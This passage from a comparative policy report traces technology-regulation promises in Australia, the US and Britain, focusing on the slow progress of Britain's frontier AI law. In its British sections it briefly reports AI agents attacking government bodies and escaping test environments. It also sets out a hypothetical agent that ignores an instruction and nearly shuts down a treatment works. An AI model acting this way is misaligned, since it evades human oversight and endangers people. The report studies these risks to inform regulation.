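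Surveys are a better guide. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the limit took effect and again in March and April 2026, when 803 took part. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share using these platforms, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children who had accounts before the limit had kept them or opened new ones. The survey relies on children's own reports and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the fall the law caused. Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* describes a separate June study, which found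 that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through shared accounts.

The regulator blames platforms for weak age checks and has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube since March. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. It introduced a bill to strengthen enforcement on 29 June, and the House passed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. In early November the government was still preparing an enforcement lawsuit.

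The Act also faces a constitutional challenge. The High Court has held that Australia's constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and that a law may restrict this freedom only in proportion to a legitimate purpose. On 3 and 4 November 2026, seven judges heard separate challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney campaign group. Reddit also argues that it does not belong in the same category as the other nine restricted platforms, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). That dispute follows partly from the Act's loose definition.

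The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, called the burden on speech "indirect and modest", since children can still see some content without an account. This is a sensible legal argument, but it fits poorly with the promise to keep children off social media, because the more children can still do online, the lighter the burden on their speech and the smaller the likely benefit. Lloyd also told the judges that it was unclear whether platforms were failing to comply because the technology was weak or because they had not used it properly. A longer inquiry might have answered part of that question before the vote. The judges had not ruled by early December.

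Acting quickly also gave Australia a year of evidence about an age limit that Britain and Canada are still preparing to introduce.

### The misinformation bill and the duty of care

In the same month, Rowland had to abandon another bill. In January 2023 Rowland had promised to give the communications regulator powers over online misinformation. The bill would have let the regulator set standards for how platforms handled content that was verifiably false and likely to cause serious harm, such as damage to public health or an election. News reporting and satire were exempt. The House passed the bill in early November 2024, but Rowland withdrew it on 24 November, conceding that it could not pass the Senate.

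Labor had no Senate majority, so it needed votes from outside the party to pass any contested bill. The Coalition supported the age limit but called the misinformation bill censorship, and the Greens and several independents also refused to support the misinformation bill. Both bills were difficult to draft and restricted speech, but the misinformation bill affected what adults could read and say about politics, while the age limit mostly affected people too young to vote.

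| | Age limit | Misinformation bill | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commitment to legislate | September 2024 | January 2023 | November 2024 |
| Bill introduced | November 2024 | September 2024 | October 2026 |
| Partner in the Senate | Coalition | None | Greens |
| Result | Passed November 2024, in force December 2025 | Withdrawn November 2024 | Passed November 2026 |

Rowland promised a duty of care in mid-November 2024, calling it a "proven, workable and flexible model", according to The New Daily (2024). Two parliamentary committees recommended one that month, so it had more expert support than the age limit, but the government had no draft. The government held an election in May 2025, changed ministers, and did not respond to an independent review of its online safety law until April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026).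 Officials were also implementing the age limit for much of this period, which may have slowed the broader law.

The last stage was quick. The government published a draft for a two-week consultation in September 2026. In the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* (2026), the Coalition objected that the draft threatened lawful speech and gave the communications minister too much power. Wells reduced her powers in the bill before introducing it in October, as The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers* (2026) reported. The Coalition still opposed the bill, but since the 2025 election Labor and the Greens had held enough Senate seats to pass it together.

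Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. In return for their support, the Greens had the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Services including games, apps and AI chatbots must reduce the risk of serious harm. The law also requires yearly risk assessments and a right to switch off algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). Companies were to get 12 months to comply, according to BriefTea's *Australia Bill Would Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms*, so the duty should bind them around the end of 2027, three years after the promise. The American ambassador objected that the law would burden American companies and lead them to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader has promised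 to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The age limit faces less risk of repeal because both main parties support it.

### Why Congress passed the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate used an AI app to turn photographs of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to have them removed. In June 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

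The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it and the bill lapsed in January. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it, and the Senate again passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2.

Rand Paul stopped the Kids Online Safety Act from passing this way. The intimate images bill was easier to accept than the Act's broad duty of care because it covered one recognisable kind of image, which nearly every state had already legislated against. Berry and other victims could also describe exactly which images the law would remove.

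Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap supported the bill. Their support probably made it easier to pass, but it is poor evidence that companies decide which bills succeed. Large platforms already banned these images, so the law required little of them beyond faster removal. Companies' support often depends on how narrow a bill is, so it is hard to separate the effect of their support from the effect of the bill's narrowness.

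President Trump's backing only partly explains the bill's quick passage, because the Senate first passed it before he took office. His support and his wife Melania's public campaign probably mattered more in the House, where leaders had let the bill lapse in January but put it to a vote in April.

### A removal duty without an appeal

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that these images cause serious harm but objected to the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, shared many of their concerns. The criminal offence has an exception for images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty does not.

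Suppose a small forum hosts a news photograph of a topless protest, and someone who dislikes the protesters falsely claims to be one of them and requests its removal. The forum's only moderator has 48 hours to decide. If she leaves up an image that she should have removed, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek a fine. If she removes it in good faith, the Act protects the forum from liability, even if the photograph was lawful. The Act gives the person who posted it no right to contest the decision and sets no specific penalty for a false request.

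American copyright law has provided both a reply procedure and a penalty for knowingly false claims since 1998. A reply procedure would suit intimate images less well, because restoring one by mistake could do lasting harm, but a penalty for knowingly false requests doesn't carry that risk. However, any House amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate, where one objection could have stopped its quick passage, and the House left the Senate's text unchanged.

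Critics also feared that the FTC would enforce the Act selectively. Trump encouraged this fear in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

The criminal offence applied at once, and the Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The removal duty came into force after 23 months, slightly longer than Britain's deepfake offence took, but companies knew the date a year ahead. On 20 May the FTC announced warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America, 2026). In September it was still explaining to the public how to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have brought a case against a platform yet.

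The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many images they remove, so outsiders cannot tell how often people misuse it.

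## Britain's promised law on the most powerful AI models

Labour's manifesto promised, in the same sentence, to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes and to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Parliament passed the deepfake offence a year later, but two and a half years after the manifesto the government had still not introduced an AI bill. Ministers planned a short one, postponed it to stay aligned with Washington, and then planned a longer one that never appeared. In October 2026, under a new prime minister, they proposed a clause on AI in a cyber security bill. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release because he thought Britain could lose access to them as a result.

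### A short bill that ministers never published

The pledge weakened within weeks of the election. In July 2024 the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for the coming session, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording more tentative than the manifesto's. The accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

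Britain already had a body that could enforce a simple version of the promise. The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities and checks whether their safeguards work, so that companies can fix faults before release. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share models.

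The planned bill would have required companies to submit large models to AISI before public release, according to the blog post *UK AI bill on ice* (2026). This was a modest step, since the leading companies were already sharing models voluntarily. Ministers would still have had to decide which models were large enough to count, how long AISI could take, and what would happen if it found something alarming. The government never published a text, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

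### Waiting for Washington, then for copyright

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US government. After that, a British testing law would have required more of American companies than their own government did. In February, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

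Around the same time, Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs there was "no bill at the moment". *UK AI bill on ice* reports that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now expected summer at the earliest. Government sources described the bill as "properly in the background".

None of the usual obstacles had appeared by then. There was no text for a committee to criticise on free-speech or privacy grounds, and no election was due until 2029. AI companies may have lobbied for the delay, but the government's wish not to diverge from Washington would have been enough to cause it.

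The bill then became tied to a dispute about copyright. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected. The argument in Parliament that had held up the deepfake offence ended in June 2025 with a requirement that ministers report on copyright and AI within nine months. By then Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was planning a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next session of Parliament.

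A duty to test AI models would have applied to a few companies and drawn on work that AISI already did, while copyright set two large industries against each other and ministers had no settled policy on it. Combining the two subjects meant that the safety rules had to wait for the copyright dispute, much as Canada's platform rules had to wait for an argument about hate crime. But ministers may have had little choice, because peers had just attached the copyright argument to a data bill and would probably have done the same to any AI bill, even a short one.

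The next session opened on 13 May 2026. Jones reports that the King's Speech announced bills on subjects including cyber security, digital identity and facial recognition, but did not mention an AI bill.

### Testers lose access without any law

By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had joined the Cabinet. The pledge was receiving more attention after AI agents from American companies reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes growing pressure to legislate and a government that could not agree on how far rules should go.

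At the Labour conference, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could evade human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

This was a poor reason to drop the pledge. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but probably isn't committing a crime. The law also has little effect on models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The manifesto's "handful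 of companies" are mostly American, and their models reach British users whether or not anyone could lawfully build them in Britain.

Meanwhile, AISI's voluntary access to new models was failing. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said that the developers were American companies and that Washington had the same policy for every new frontier model.

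Ministers responded by negotiating. Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had worked with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. This shows that negotiation can work, but AISI still had no right to access the next model.

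### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government had one suitable bill before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, energy companies and water companies, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that ministers introduced it in November 2025 and that it completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026. Lords committee sittings followed on 1 and 3 September.

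Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that peers wanted emergency powers over AI, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. They were in a weak position to insist, because the Lords had sent the bill to a Grand Committee, which does not hold votes and can amend it only if nobody present objects. Five weeks later ministers were still considering how to strengthen the bill.

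Ministers set out their plans in the 12 October statement and in a Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The main worry was loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight. Ministers wanted to find out how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which differed from his message at the party conference.

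A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation with industry to follow.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the clause, Smith (2026) describes a much broader power. On her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model.

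Suppose a water company lets an American developer's AI agent adjust its pumps, and the agent ignores an instruction and nearly shuts down a treatment works. Rules on near misses could require the water company to report the incident. If the developer also counted as a critical supplier, officials could examine the model and order more tests. But the government gains no such power when a student uses the same developer's chatbot to write an essay.

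Labour's manifesto promised rules for the few developers with the most powerful models. The clause instead covers developers that essential services depend on, so it could include a small company whose modest model runs a power station. It would probably cover the leading developers too, since their models are in use almost everywhere. But officials would have a reason to intervene only once an essential service was using a model, whereas the short bill would have sent every large model to AISI before anyone could use it.

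The clause also leaves the hard decisions to later regulations, in which ministers must settle which incidents and near misses organisations must report and what a developer must do. Royal Assent alone therefore does not oblige any AI developer to do anything. The stage after Royal Assent can take years, as it did with Britain's Online Safety Act, when Ofcom published its register of the largest services nearly three years after the Act passed.

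The government wrote the clause quickly and left little time to examine it. Smith expected the debates on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill four months earlier, and when a bill returns from the Lords they consider only the Lords' amendments. The Lords committee that checks the powers bills give ministers had reported in July, before the clause existed. Her objection is fair, although ministers could answer that Parliament had already waited two years for a bill that would have allowed a proper debate.

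### The committee's ten gaps

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, most of whose members are Labour MPs, heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies must not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

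The committee published its first report on 18 November, four weeks after the government tabled its clause. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps at different stages of a model's life cycle.

| Point in a model's life | What the committee found missing or too weak |
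|---|---|
| Throughout | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk; protection for whistleblowers |
| While the company builds the model and uses it internally | Controls on training, internal use and containment |
| Before release | A legal power of access to models; independent checks on companies' safety claims; a requirement for evidence that the model is safe |
| At a release that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards |
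| After release | Mandatory incident reporting; a power to restrict or halt a model; liability and redress for people who are harmed |

A release is irreversible when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then keep a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it or force users to install a fix. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way.

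The short bill planned in 2024 would have closed one of the ten gaps, the missing power of access. It would perhaps have closed part of another, because AISI could have checked some of the companies' claims. It would not have dealt with models that escape during development. The committee says AI agents have already broken out of test environments, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. The delay has made the promised law harder to write, because the bill that would have satisfied most people in 2024 now looks incomplete.

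Some gaps in Britain's powers over AI models are much harder to close than others. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A power to stop a release requires a decision about how much risk is too much. Parliament had the same kind of problem with lawful but harmful posts. A duty to give AISI a copy of the model doesn't require that decision, because AISI can test a model without a statutory definition of acceptable risk. Drafting difficulty may explain why Britain has no power to halt a model, but it is a poor explanation for why AISI has no right of access.

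Protecting human rights is not an obstacle to the law either. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September that the law on AI was too weak. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes existing laws as patchy and confused, with no single body co-ordinating regulation. It objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm.

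The business committee suggests that Britain may need targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention, since it does not expect one law to solve everything. It also accepts that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a response is due in January 2027.

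### Would a testing law cost Britain access to new models?

Reynolds gave a partial answer in a BBC interview on 6 December. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He warned that if Britain took a legal step, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear. That week the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

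His warning about access could mean that British customers might get new models late or never, or that AISI might no longer be able to test models before release. The evidence for each claim is different.

The best evidence on customers is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

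Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, or about 27 British cases in eight years. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation. That supports part of Reynolds's argument, since companies sometimes hold back products because of European rules. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take this risk into account.

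But the study gives little reason to expect Britain to lose the best models. Britain never had to wait for a model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use it immediately. Delays became less common, and the researchers found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. Smith cites the 7 percent figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access, but by 2026 that was out of date.

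The delays were mainly caused by data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data, and were more common for models that handle images, audio or video. A safety test raises different issues. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but Britain had fewer delays. The researchers attribute this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower explanation of how the rules apply. This suggests that a short testing duty with clear deadlines would deter companies less than a broad power that ministers define later.

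The study can't show what a testing law would do, because Britain has never had one. The closest comparison is the EU's AI Act, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it had delayed models. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable. The EU is also a far larger market, so a company that accepts its rules to keep hundreds of millions of potential customers might not do the same for Britain alone.

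How much a British law delayed a model would also depend on what the law required. Suppose an American company plans a worldwide launch on 1 April. The US government reviews the model until 25 March and asks the company not to show it to anyone else before then, and AISI needs three weeks for its own tests. Under the present arrangement, the company can launch in Britain on 1 April even if AISI has not finished testing the model or has never seen it. If a law made the company wait for AISI's results, British customers would get the model on 15 April. If a law only made the company hand over the model before launch, the launch would not be delayed, but AISI would finish its tests two weeks after the public started using the model.

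Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law that makes companies wait. Against a simple duty to hand over models, it holds only if companies would rather give up the British market than let AISI see their models. That seems unlikely of companies that have shared models with AISI for years, although it could become likelier if Washington objected.

His concern is more plausible about AISI's own access. Constantin, citing a report in the Guardian, notes that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. A company risks less by showing an unfinished model to testers who cannot punish it. If the testers could fine the company or block its product, its lawyers might advise it to share as little as the law allowed, as late as possible.

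The events of September, however, are a reason not to rely on goodwill. AISI lost access because of a company's own decision and a request from the White House, at a time when no British law required anything. American national security policy has also restricted customers directly. According to the GovAI study, US export controls led Anthropic to pull both its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it had offered to selected users. The researchers think national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

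A British statute would not remove that barrier. If AISI had had a legal right to the September models, the companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government, and they might have postponed the British launch instead. A duty that took effect only after an American review would avoid most of the conflict, but Britain would have to wait for that review before testing each model, possibly with very little time left before launch.

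Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the claim that no single country could pass such a law, and other governments have already legislated on frontier models (see "What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments"). Britain's Online Safety Act binds foreign companies that serve British users. WhatsApp did not leave over it, but Ofcom has not yet used the disputed power over encrypted messages, so the case does not show what a company would do if Britain enforced a rule the company strongly disliked. Byrne's reply also does not settle how companies would respond to Parliament's terms.

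Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the government's own clause. If Smith describes the clause correctly, ministers had asked Parliament seven weeks earlier for power to make foreign developers test their models. Ministers could argue that this power covers only risks to essential services and would not delay every new model. But if any legal requirement on these companies put access at risk, the clause would too, and the government evidently thought that risk worth taking.

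The government would prefer an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants a global code on AI to follow. A code with binding rules would reduce the danger that Reynolds described, because a company could not avoid the rules by leaving one country. Such a code would need US consent, and the wish to stay aligned with Washington stalled the short British bill in 2025.

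## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Five of the nine promises became statutes, which took between three months and six years. The other four had not become law by December 2026.

| Promise | Pledge | First bill | Enactment | Duty bound | Months to enactment / to duty | What lawmakers removed | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK online safety | May 2018 | March 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 (illegal content), July 2025 (children) | 65 / 82 and 86 | Duty on lawful content harmful to adults | Before introduction, then in the Commons |
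| Canada online harms | September 2019 | June 2021 (users), February 2024 (platforms) | None yet | None yet | 86 so far | Most of the 24-hour removal rule; human rights complaints | Before introduction; two bills lapsed |
| US Kids Online Safety Act | February 2022 | February 2022 | None yet | None yet | 58 so far | Duty of care, in the House version | House leadership |
| EU ePrivacy Regulation | January 2017 | January 2017 | Withdrawn February 2025 | Never | 97 to withdrawal | Everything | Council, then trilogues |
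| India data protection | July 2017 | December 2019 | August 2023 | May 2027 (scheduled) | 72 / 117 | Limits on state exemptions; compensation | Between bills, then commencement |
| UK deepfake creation offence | April 2024 | September 2024 (a peer's own bill) | June 2025 | February 2026 | 14 / 22 | Nothing important | Lapse, then commencement |
| UK rules on frontier AI | June 2024 | None | None yet | None yet | 30 so far | The whole planned bill | Before introduction |
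| Australia age limit | September 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 | December 2025 | 3 / 15 | Nothing important | Nowhere |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 (removal duty) | 11 / 23 | Nothing important | One short lapse |

The first row shows how the choice of starting date changes the result. According to the official notes to the British statute, *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the government published its White Paper in April 2019. Royal Assent came 54 months later, and the duties protecting children took effect 75 months after the White Paper. But Matt Hancock had committed the government to legislate in May 2018, 11 months before the White Paper, so the table gives 65 months to Royal Assent and 86 to the children's duties. The row leaves out the Conservatives' 2015 promise on pornography sites, which took just over ten years to bind anyone. Figures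 in the other rows are rounded to the nearest month, and unfinished cases are counted up to early December 2026.

### Where the months went

In Britain, Canada and India, most of the delay came when no government bill was before parliament. The rows for British online safety, Canada, India and British AI rules add up to 315 months, counting to the first duties in Britain and the scheduled date in India. A parliament had a relevant government bill before it for only about 67 of those months, roughly a fifth. Ministers spent the rest preparing, consulting, redesigning or, after enactment, waiting to bring duties into force.

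In Washington and Brussels, legislators had a draft text from the first day, and progress stalled because two chambers or institutions disagreed. The people to watch are therefore ministers in the first group of countries, and whoever controls the agenda in Washington and Brussels.

Nine causes come up in these cases: drafting difficulty, rights objections, lobbying, elections, changes of minister, bundling, the state's own interests, dependence on foreign firms, and scandals. If each can be present or absent, there are 512 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases also overlap, since three are British and two of those come from one sentence in one manifesto. They were chosen partly because they are well known, so they are not evidence of how often promises stall. They are more useful for weakening an explanation than for proving one, because a case may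 have a stall without the supposed cause, or the cause without a stall.

### Vague harms and difficult drafting

Promises about vaguely defined harms have, to a fair extent, taken longest, as we would expect if drafting difficulty caused the stalls. An intimate image of an identifiable person is easy to recognise, and the two laws about such images took 11 and 14 months to enact. General laws on harmful online material took 65 months in Britain and have so far taken 86 in Canada and 58 in the United States.

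Australia offers a closer comparison, because one government made two promises about two months apart. The age limit passed in three months. It depends on whether a user is under 16, so the bill did not have to define harm. The duty of care depends on what counts as serious harm, and it took two years. The comparison is still imperfect, because the two bills needed different partners in the Senate and officials were busy with the age limit.

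Complexity explains other cases less well. Ministers left Britain's 2017 age checks and its deepfake offence unused after the texts were finished, and a duty to give AISI access to new models would be fairly simple to write. The ePrivacy Regulation was complicated, but it also had a favourable procedure. In a thesis on how long EU laws take, Hobmaier found that the EU handles both simple and complex policy better through regulations and through proposals that governments decide by qualified majority. Hobmaier also found that conflict between governments in the Council strongly affects how well the EU handles either kind, which better describes what happened to ePrivacy.

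Governments can also postpone difficult decisions. Australia left defining "reasonable steps" to its regulator, and Canada's Bill C-34 leaves even the minimum age to regulations. Someone still has to do this work, and it can run late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies late technical standards, which industry bodies write, as a key reason the EU delayed its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

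### Rights objections need someone with a veto

Rights review can be expected to remove duties that restrict lawful speech and leave narrow ones alone, and most of the cuts follow this pattern. Britain dropped its duty on lawful but harmful content, Canada separated its hate crime provisions from its rules for platforms, and the US House of Representatives removed the duty of care. Australia's misinformation bill failed in the same week that its age limit passed. The two laws on intimate images kept their central provisions, and Britain's became tougher as it went through Parliament.

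The pattern holds less well for timing. British committees objected to the duty on lawful content 16 months before ministers removed it. Australia's human rights committee doubted that the age limit was proportionate, but Parliament passed it anyway. Objections succeeded when somebody who could stop the bill agreed with them. *The House Throws Spaghetti at the Wall with Messy Kids Online Safety Package*, from the American technology policy campaign group Public Knowledge, attributes the failure of the 2024 bill to Speaker Mike Johnson's free-speech concerns, although 91 senators had voted for it.

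India's law and the ePrivacy Regulation do not fit this pattern, because both were supposed to protect a right. Courts can strike down a law that restricts rights too far but can rarely make a legislature pass one that protects them, so legal review slows some technology laws without speeding up others.

### Lobbying and public attention

If lobbying shaped these laws, successive texts should move towards what companies had already asked for. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals for the EU's Digital Omnibus with large technology firms' lobbying positions and concluded that the firms had shaped the bill "article by article". As with the ePrivacy text, matches alone do not prove influence, and a fair test must also count the demands that were not met.

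On that test, the companies' record is mixed. They got much of what they wanted from the Council on ePrivacy and from the House on the duty of care. They failed to get protection for encryption written into Britain's Act or to delay Australia's age limit.

Lobbying spending is an even poorer guide, since it may rise either because lobbying works or because governments are proposing more laws that worry companies. Large technology companies spent €73 million on influencing EU policy in 2026, nearly 60 percent more than in 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*. In the United States, *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports 265 percent more lobbyist activity on AI than three years earlier.

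*Lobbying and policy change*, a book that followed 98 issues in Washington, found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. This difficulty helps companies that want to stop a new duty, because they are defending existing law and the duty's campaigners have to change it.

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", salience being how much the public cares about an issue. In his view, companies do best in "quiet politics", where officials and experts settle technical questions with little press coverage.

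Some clauses in the nine cases give this theory some support. Canada halved the largest administrative penalty for platforms, as a share of revenue, while the press concentrated on the age limit. India removed the right to compensation in a bill that Parliament passed in about a week. National officials spent four years in closed meetings on the ePrivacy text that let phone companies reuse location records. All three changes suit companies, and few voters heard of any of them. When the Greens bargained in public over Australia's duty of care, the maximum penalty went up. However, the public record does not show that companies asked for the Canadian or Indian changes, so the theory helps identify clauses worth investigating but does not establish who was responsible for them.

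The Kids Online Safety Act fits the pattern even though few technology bills have had more publicity. Most of the publicity was about harm to children, while the bill's fate depended on the House timetable. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that the public has a limited attention span and that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are watching. Voters have little to watch when a leader never schedules a vote.

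### Firms that a government cannot do without

The 2021 article also urges researchers to pay more attention to structural power, the influence a company has because a country depends on it. Such a company may get its way without lobbying, and this power can be limited to particular industries. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government made deals with German car makers, on which the country's growth relied, while it imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks.

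British policy on AI has a similar split. Ministers banned nudification tools about six months after announcing the ban, but they have not introduced a bill on frontier developers in 30 months. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, came close to stating the theory when he rejected a testing law for fear of losing access to the best models. According to Constantin, he added that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Besides dependence, the two cases differ in that nudification tools are easier to define than dangerous models and hardly anyone defends them.

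India's retreat on data storage also fits, although open lobbying by foreign companies and American senators could explain it without structural power. Australia fits less well, because it also relies on American platforms but passed a duty of care over the American ambassador's objections. Perhaps a government fears losing Instagram less than it fears losing the most capable AI, or perhaps Australian ministers did not believe that the platforms would leave.

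### The state's own interests

Two of the nine promises would have put important limits on governments, and in both cases governments tried to escape them. India's government used exemptions for state bodies, and the Council used ePrivacy clauses on data retention and national security. The timing of India's law served the same interest, because the section that helps officials withhold information took effect long before companies' main duties.

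Companies had little to gain from any of this. None of the nine cases contradicts the explanation, but only two support it, and the governments involved did not describe their motives this way.

### Elections, new ministers and crowded bills

Bills lapsed at elections in Britain and Canada, and the Kids Online Safety Act lapsed twice at the end of a Congress. The length of the delay depended mostly on what politicians did next. Canadian ministers' first bill lapsed with the 2021 election, and they took 30 months to introduce one on platforms. The Take It Down Act lapsed in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again the following month. The ePrivacy Regulation could not lapse at an election, but it was still not adopted after eight years. Australia's approaching election probably sped up the age limit.

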